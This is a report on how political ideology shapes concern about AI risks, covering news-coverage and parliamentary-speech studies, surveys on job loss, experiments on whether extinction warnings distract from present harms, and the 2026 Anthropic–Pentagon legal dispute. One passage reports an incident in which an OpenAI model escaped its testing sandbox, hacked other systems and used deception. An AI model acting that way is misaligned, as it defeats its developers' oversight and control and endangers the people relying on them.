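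Navigator also asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency, similar to the one that approves medicines, got 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. Seventeen percent trusted none of the choices.

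## Which AI risks news outlets and parliaments of left and right discuss

Journalists and politicians decide for themselves which dangers of AI to raise, whereas polls cover only the dangers that pollsters choose to ask about. Researchers have tallied which dangers they raised in the news of six countries and in the speeches of 33 parliaments.

### What American outlets covered

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched a news database for 40 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "predictive policing". After some filtering they had 178,172 links, but they could download only 31,252 articles because of paywalls and dead pages.

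GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picked out articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each harmful effect, and assigned it to one of seven categories. The categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The model found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles, 7,983 of them American.

The researchers classified the American outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers place news sources on a scale from left to right. Mashable, Slate and Vox counted as left, for example, and Hot Air and the Daily Caller as right. The table covers only articles that reported at least one harm, and shows the share of each side's articles that mentioned each category of risk.

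| Risk category | Left outlets | Right outlets | Right minus left | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% | −11.0 | 34.89 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% | +6.9 | 84.87 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% | +11.2 | 116.52 |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | −0.8 | 13.55 |

In the chi-square test, coverage of all seven categories varied across the five groups of outlets, from left to right, by more than chance would explain (p < 0.01). With nearly 8,000 articles, however, even small differences pass the test. Misinformation passed because outlets nearer the centre covered it less, although left and right outlets covered it almost equally.

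Dividing the chi-square figure by the number of articles and taking the square root measures the strength of an association on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is 0.12 for discrimination, 0.10 for malicious use, 0.07 for socioeconomic and environmental risks and 0.04 for misinformation. These associations are weak, partly because only 5.8% of the American articles came from right-wing outlets.

That 5.8% is about 460 articles, and five websites published 430 of them. One of the five, NewsBusters, exists to criticize what it considers liberal bias in the media, so it is unsurprising that it also reported such bias in chatbots. Articles from the same site also tend to resemble each other, but the test treats each one as independent and therefore overstates how certain the results are.

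Outlets rated "right-center" mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks more than any other group, at 40.2%. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business published more than nine in ten of that group's articles. So the business press wrote a good deal about AI's economic harms, while a handful of conservative opinion sites wrote less.

The American pattern may not hold in other countries. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the British press in which right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, including automation, while left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination and privacy. Coverage also differed more between countries than between the American left and right. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.7% of South African articles and 25.2% of Israeli ones, though in each of those countries a single newspaper supplied more than 70% of the articles.

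### Opposite stories in the same category

Left-wing and right-wing outlets both covered discrimination by AI, although the table makes it look like a right-wing concern, and they wrote about different victims. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that content filters flagged negative comments about women more readily than the same comments about men. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. They also covered Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because facial recognition had matched her to a carjacking suspect.

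Stories about misuse split the same way. Right-wing outlets warned that the government would use AI to push a left-wing agenda and remove conservative opinion from the internet. Left-wing outlets warned that AI would spread extremist content and help conspiracy theorists make baseless claims about voter fraud. In both categories, each side feared that AI would serve its opponents, roughly as Kahan's theory would predict.

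These examples also show why the categories are a poor guide to the three worries discussed here. A government using AI to silence its critics is a clear case of power concentration, but it counted as misuse. The socioeconomic category included the concentration of power and wealth among the owners of AI, along with job losses, weak regulation, reckless competition between developers and environmental damage. Right-wing outlets could have scored low on that category because they ignored the environment, even if they wrote about jobs as often as other outlets did.

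Allaham and colleagues put misalignment in the same category as ordinary software failures. Within that category, left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable systems and weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. The study illustrates this difference with quotations but does not measure it, so it only weakly suggests that conservative readers saw more warnings about misalignment. This fits polls from the time, since Republicans were the more worried party in 2023. The articles were all published before Trump returned to office, and outlets that feared what the government might do with AI under Biden may fear it less now.

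GPT-4o's mistakes add some uncertainty. The researchers measured its accuracy with F1 scores, which combine the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4o scored 0.82 at picking out articles that described an effect of AI and 0.90 at assigning harms to categories, each measured on 300 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. Scores for individual categories ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. The researchers found an effect in 77% of their sample, but the model found one in only 67% of all the articles, so it probably missed some. We can't tell from an overall score whether it made more mistakes with one side's articles than with the other's.

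### Threat or opportunity in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, focused more closely on one worry, AI's effect on work. They gathered 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House of Representatives, between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 that might concern AI. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to identify the 5,317 that connected AI with work.

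Speeches about AI and work are still rare, but their share rose from about one in 520 in 2023 to about one in 175 in early 2026.

Gemini labelled each speech according to whether it presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity, or both. The researchers didn't give it the speaker's party, though politicians often make that obvious. They then estimated how often speeches from each party family received each label, allowing for differences between countries and years.

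| Party family | Threat | Opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Evenly split between regulation and adoption |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Faster adoption |
| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | About a third | 80–86% | Faster adoption |
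| Radical right | About a third or slightly more | 80–86% | Faster adoption |

All the party families discussed AI and work at broadly similar rates, but the right mostly talked about productivity and competitiveness rather than danger.

Surprisingly, radical-right parties sounded much like conservatives. They had a reason to campaign on job losses, because earlier research in several countries found that workers whose jobs were exposed to automation were more likely to support them. Many of their voters are probably also hierarchical communitarians, and Kahan's theory predicts that such people would worry about jobs. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries suit these parties' usual message better than workplace regulation does.

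"Threat" also covers more than job loss. Job displacement and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of the threats, employers' control over workers 19.5%, falling behind in the AI economy 14.8%, and gaps in skills 12.5%. A politician who fears falling behind will probably want more AI. Chueri and Törnberg don't break these topics down by party family, so some of the right's warnings may have had little to do with layoffs.

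Parties in government were somewhat more optimistic than parties in opposition, even within the same party family. Holding office, as well as conservatism, may therefore help explain why Republicans became less worried about AI than Democrats. But the party-family figures combine 33 countries, most with several parties, and do not describe Democrats and Republicans.

### The remedies that parties propose

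Chueri and Törnberg sorted policy proposals into four kinds: speeding up AI adoption, restricting AI, training people for it, and compensating those who lose out because of it.

| Remedy | Share of all proposals | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and the media (36.1%) |
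| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (45.6%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%) |

Less than a fifth of politicians' proposals were aimed at workers who might lose their jobs, through safeguards against displacement, retraining or compensation. Safeguards made up 27.2% of the regulatory proposals, or about 6% of all proposals. By the same calculation, retraining made up about 9% of all proposals. These figures are rough because the smaller topics come from an automatic grouping of summaries.

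Worker training was about equally popular across the party families. It can prepare workers for new jobs or help those who lose theirs, so politicians can support it without predicting whether AI will create or destroy jobs. In Britain, for example, a Labour speaker acknowledged that AI would displace workers and offered them free AI training.

The little support for compensation came almost entirely from the left. For example, a speaker from Canada's New Democratic Party linked AI's replacement of workers to employment insurance. Compensation here includes income support, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income. Taxes on machines that replace workers count as regulation because they are meant to discourage replacement, so the table lists some proposals that a voter would call redistribution under regulation.

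Gemini's labels were accurate enough to support the main pattern. On whether a speech concerned AI and work, they matched the lead researcher's for 97.8% of 538 speeches. On the same speeches, Gemini's F1 scores were 0.893 for threats and opportunities and 0.878 for remedies. On 190 speeches chosen to be difficult and labelled by a second person, agreement on relevance fell to 85.8% and the F1 score for remedies fell to 0.828.

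Such errors distort rare categories most. If Gemini had wrongly labeled just 1% of the other proposals as compensation, those mistakes would make up about 40% of the category. But even if Gemini had missed half of the real compensation proposals, they would still make up less than 5% of all proposals.

### Who expects to lose a job

Neither count measures belief. An editor may run a story because it will attract readers, and a politician may praise AI in public while privately expecting layoffs. A count can also change because different people are speaking. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its release. The tone became more critical mainly because sceptics joined the conversation later, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

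Surveys show that many more people expect AI to cut jobs than the speeches suggest. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes a study of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of them, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more work than it creates. The researchers, from Munich and Vienna, showed that this belief makes people less satisfied with democracy and less likely to join political debates about future technology. If so, the people most worried about their jobs may be putting the least pressure on politicians.

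In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

The true gap between white-collar and manual workers may be smaller than 11 points, because part of it could reflect a difference between countries. The Indian sample came from an online panel in which 84% of workers were white-collar, so Indians make up more of the white-collar group than of the manual group. They were also especially likely to name automation as the greatest threat to their careers.

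Workers who expect AI to replace them also don't always fear it. Among workers who expected to be replaced, Jacobs found that roughly half of those who valued purpose, company or status above pay thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with only 23% of those who cared most about pay. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence (2025)* argues that highly exposed workers in Western Europe tend to expect better pay and prospects from AI, and that exposure therefore weakens support for redistribution. Weaker support would help explain why so few politicians offer compensation.

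Jacobs found no significant link between expecting to be replaced by AI and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Earlier automation mostly threatened routine manual work, while AI seems to worry office workers, who may be less drawn to the radical right. In Britain, expecting to be replaced was more strongly associated with left-wing views on redistribution and corporate power among white-collar workers than among manual workers. So the radical right may be quiet about AI and jobs partly because the workers worried about AI are not its voters. Another reason, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), is that making AI a political issue reduces its potential to mobilise people.

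Jacobs asked workers how much guaranteed income they would need to quit their jobs. About three-quarters said they would quit for their current salary or less, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. People may answer differently when the money is real, but some evidently want something from work that government compensation can't replace.

### Job loss or its remedy

Left and right seem to disagree less about whether AI will destroy jobs than about how much job losses matter compared with AI's benefits, and about whether to restrain AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that right-wing politicians usually talk about something other than job losses, but nobody has counted how often politicians deny that AI will destroy jobs.

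The disagreement is about the risk as well as the remedies. Hunter (2026), in *Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets*, analysed party members' interviews, speeches and debates from 2016 to 2025 in OECD countries, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Ideology significantly affected both their concern about job losses and their support for regulation to protect workers. These are also public statements, so they may reflect what a party wants its members to emphasise.

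Social democrats generally proposed regulation when they described AI as a threat to work, and overwhelmingly proposed adoption when they described it as an opportunity. Their view of what AI does may have led them to these policies, but a politician who already wants regulation also has good reason to start by describing AI as a threat.

Voters who agree that jobs will disappear can still disagree about what to do. Dolan describes one group that expects some losses but would focus on preparing workers for new jobs. In the United States, both parties' voters want the government to protect workers, but that could mean offering training or limiting what employers may automate.

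Politicians who disagree about how to respond to job losses from AI can still agree to measure them. In November 2025 two US senators, one from each party, introduced a bill to make major companies and federal agencies report layoffs and other job effects of AI every quarter. According to *AI Answerability* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025), the Department of Labor would compile and publish the figures. The reports could show how many jobs were being lost to AI, which could be useful both to a senator who wanted to slow adoption and to one who wanted to speed it up.

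## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

People with different fears about AI could be allies, since a law that slowed AI companies down might satisfy several groups, but they could become rivals if the public's concern is limited. According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to human extinction from AI reduces concern about its present harms. If this is true, campaigns about misalignment weaken campaigns about job losses, even when both groups of campaigners want stricter rules.

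### Who thinks extinction is a distraction

The argument spread in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of companies building the technology signed it. In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) notes that they compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. They also said that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

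Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that deprives workers of wages they are owed. They thought company labs were publishing junk research about imaginary dangers and that this research misdirected regulators. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power.

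Critics use "distraction" to mean both a psychological effect and an institutional one. Agar and Vilaça apply to AI the idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which becoming more afraid of one danger leaves a person less afraid of others. The institutional effect arises because legislators have limited hours and foundations have limited money. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, for example, recommends that policymakers with shrinking resources give most of their time to more urgent risks. The public could stay just as worried about biased software while a parliament spent all its time on extinction, so evidence about one effect doesn't establish whether the other is happening.

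The word also implies that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. Price, a philosopher, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that could end the species. In one frequently cited survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was 5%, which is half a million times higher. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but someone who puts the risk at even a small fraction of 5% will think the shift of attention to extinction is justified.

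Price would prefer that people work on both kinds of risk, and so would Brauner and Chan. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, their August 2023 article in TIME, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent the extinction threats.

### How to tell whether two worries compete

Testing the psychological version requires an experiment. Researchers show a warning about extinction to a randomly chosen group, show nothing to the rest, and ask everyone how worried they are about job losses. If the people who saw the warning are less worried about job losses than the rest, the two worries compete. If they are more worried, the worries reinforce each other.

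A poll can't replace the experiment, because anxious people may worry about everything. Suppose half of a group is anxious by temperament and rates both extinction and job losses 8 out of 10, while the calm half rates both 3. Everyone then reads a warning that raises their rating for extinction by 1 and lowers their rating for job losses by 1. The anxious people now give 9 and 7, and the calm people give 4 and 2. The warning has reduced everyone's concern about jobs, but the people most afraid of extinction are still the most afraid of job losses, so a pollster would conclude that the two worries go together.

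Surveys tend to find that people who worry about one AI risk also worry more about others, as Palm and colleagues found with their list of eight outcomes. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation. Neither result shows how a new warning affects a person's other worries.

Rankings have the opposite problem. If a warning moves extinction from third place to first, another risk must move down, even if the person now worries more about everything on the list.

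### Three experiments with news headlines

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries about AI. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered their hypotheses, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

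Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines each, with their opening lines. One group saw headlines about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

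Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how likely the problem was to occur within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it did ("impact"). Hoes and Gilardi added likelihood and impact in Study 2 because they realised that people might be mixing the two together when answering the capability question.

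The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with the control group. A P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
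| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
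| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by about 6–7% of the five-point scale's range, which is reasonable for five headlines. The distraction hypothesis predicts that such headlines lower ratings of present harms, but those ratings were higher in six of seven comparisons, although only the difference in Study 1 is clearly more than chance.

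The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, whose adjusted P value of 0.051 is too close to the usual 0.05 threshold to dismiss. It could be a contrast effect, since biased hiring software may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the fall did not recur in Study 3. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 there implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points would be surprising. Weighting the two studies equally gives an average fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale. Half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, which may explain part of the difference.

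Extinction warnings probably don't make people care much less about present harms, though they may make those harms seem slightly less serious. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. This statement is more cautious than the article's title and closer to the evidence.

The article also concludes that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and considers extinction a serious danger, objected that participants had only rated extinction as less likely. His objection seems right, since they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. Those ratings would be strange if participants meant them literally, but a ten-point scale leaves little room to show that the end of humanity would be far worse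 than misinformation.

A bigger limitation is that these three measures cover beliefs about harms, not priorities. Someone can still think biased software is common and serious but decide to give money only to groups that work on extinction. Because the control group read nothing, the comparison includes any effect of reading five headlines about AI, whatever their subject. Reading headlines for a few minutes is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

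### Effects that still need an experiment

A warning about misalignment, labour displacement or power concentration could change concern about either of the other two, so there are six effects to test. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of one, the effect of warnings about misalignment on concern about labour displacement. They included job losses among AI's immediate harms but combined them with bias and misinformation, and their article does not discuss concentrated power.

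It also doesn't estimate whether headlines about present harms reduce fear of extinction, although one group saw only such headlines. That effect may differ from the effect of extinction headlines on worry about present harms. A story about AI taking over the world makes AI seem powerful, which could make other harms seem more plausible, whereas a story about mortgage software that wrongly rejects Black applicants makes AI seem crude, which could make a takeover seem less plausible.

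The article reports only averages, which is its most important gap on the question of worldview. Averages could hide liberals and conservatives moving in opposite directions, as individualists and communitarians did after reading about nanotechnology. Coppock's work on persuasion suggests that such splits are unusual, but only results by ideology could rule one out here.

A newer experiment could test whether fear of losing jobs to AI strengthens fear of concentrated power. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* registers a survey experiment, scheduled for 16–27 June 2026, that randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions and, separately, to one of two conditions that vary information about capital. The listed outcomes include people's expectations for the labour market, their support for regulating AI, and their views on wealth inequality and taxing capital, but nothing on misalignment.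 If a video about job losses made people more willing to tax the owners of capital, that would suggest that fear of displacement strengthens at least the economic side of the fear of concentrated power.

### Which messages people say would move them

Some campaigners have tested which danger to mention first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to press for AI regulation. The group tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

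Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total, so the scores are fairly precise despite the modest sample.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which fits the polls in which people feared misuse of AI more than AI acting by itself. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

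Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about average. A better message about extinction might have raised that theme's score too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

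This method cannot test the distraction hypothesis because it ranks messages against each other, so each choice of a message about jobs counts against three others. It also measures what people say would move them. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Individualists would be expected to react that way, and the reaction suggests that the best-scoring message may produce less political pressure than its score implies.

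Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to three habits of mind. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with things unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these habits affect opinions about AI. The third habit also depends on past events, and by the summer of 2026 people had a real incident to consider.

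Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July the script began with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, then cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which is the sort of messenger effect one would expect from the nanotechnology experiments.

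In August the script dropped the three executives and instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, then hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, future dangers that had looked like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives. The incident also makes it harder to call machines "going rogue" a fantasy, as Hanna and Bender did.

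People who heard a script that began with jobs and privacy still took catastrophe seriously once they had an example. If fear of present harms used up people's worry, they should have had little left for catastrophe. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups were small, nobody heard the parts in a different order, and the firm changed other things between rounds, such as admitting in the August script that the danger sounded like science fiction. The present harms came first in both rounds, so the improvement came from something else, most likely the incident.

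Participants in the July groups also supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives accepted particular measures, such as a way to switch AI off in a crisis, more readily than "more regulation". Someone who only wants such policies adopted may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

### Money, staff and legislative time

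Legislatures have limited time, so warnings of extinction could crowd out other AI risks there even if they don't in public opinion. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and lawmakers' attention. This version of the hypothesis is harder to test because researchers have no comparison group of legislatures that never heard the warnings.

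*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms through several effects. Such talk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, allow companies to keep public discussion on the future, and lead politicians to write bills about the future.

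The step about investment looks weak. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth, and it would also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives, and many of them had no company to promote.

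The evidence from governments in late 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more speculative dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit later that week, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That is a fair reason for one summit to specialise, but it would not justify every summit leaving out present harms.

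Groups working on AI's present harms also kept receiving money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work. ChatGPT had increased interest in every aspect of AI, so these groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the fear that they would lose funding.

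Warnings of extinction may also have had little public attention to divert. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, even around the 2023 statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, responded publicly to Hoes and Gilardi's article by saying he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. He separated the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought events had supported neither fear. He thought people who worry about AI ethics and people who worry about AI safety had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order,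 though they were generally unwilling to work together.

Mowshowitz goes further and thinks people should normally assume such claims of distraction are false. He argues that learning a new reason to fear something rarely makes the other reasons less frightening. He allows for exceptions in politics, where time is short and an opponent can answer a list of five dangers by attacking the weakest and ignoring the rest.

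One good objection to his view is that people strongly committed to one danger do sometimes dismiss the others, even if casual readers of headlines do not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, has complained that smaller modern issues derailed work on preventing it. The people who run campaigns and draft bills are more like Yudkowsky than like survey participants. Another objection is that people can hold two worries whose remedies conflict. For example, handing AI to a single trusted authority might reduce the risk of losing control of it but also concentrate power.

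Committed people don't always split into a separate camp for each danger, though. *From paperclips to bombs* traces discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members have long debated extinction from AI. After ChatGPT came out, the discussion moved towards more tangible risks, but most people who posted still wrote about the full range of risks.

Mowshowitz also thinks that, in Washington, concerns about AI ethics have mostly hurt warnings of extinction, rather than the reverse. He argues that the Trump administration associated the word "safety" with left-wing concerns about AI ethics, which made officials unwilling to hear about extinction until somebody explained the difference. This is one observer's impression, but it fits Kahan's view that people respond to what a danger has come to stand for. On this account, the two worries do not compete for attention, and conservatives reject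 warnings of extinction because the warnings remind them of AI ethics.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope instead that present harms will lead people to support rules that also cover catastrophe. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help with a dangerous model as well as a manipulative one. They admit that legislators might stop at something easier, such as age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a model that escapes its developers' control.

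## Whose power people fear in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over who decides how the American military may use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The company and the government each warned of the other having too much power. Their dispute can help test whether the fear of concentrated power is one worry or several.

### From a contract to two courts

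American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

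Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, which is a worry about error or misalignment. His objection to surveillance was about power, because he thought AI allowed kinds of spying on citizens that existing law did not address. According to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. So the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide what the military does.

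Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first option treats the company as a danger to national security, and the second treats it as essential.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump called it a radical-left company and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The same day, Hegseth announced that it was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to spying or sabotage. Soon afterwards OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. According to Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI claimed the deal included all the safety terms Anthropic had wanted.

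Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them.

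The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and that the majority held that a supplier's good intentions make no difference. Both courts could be right about the wording, since the laws differ, but their views on free speech are harder to reconcile. The appeals majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

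On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore remained in force going into December.

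### How much power each side had

In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Judge Henderson, who dissented, similarly thought that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

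Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, and that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the destiny of the armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Michael accused Amodei of wanting to "personally control the US Military". According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company".

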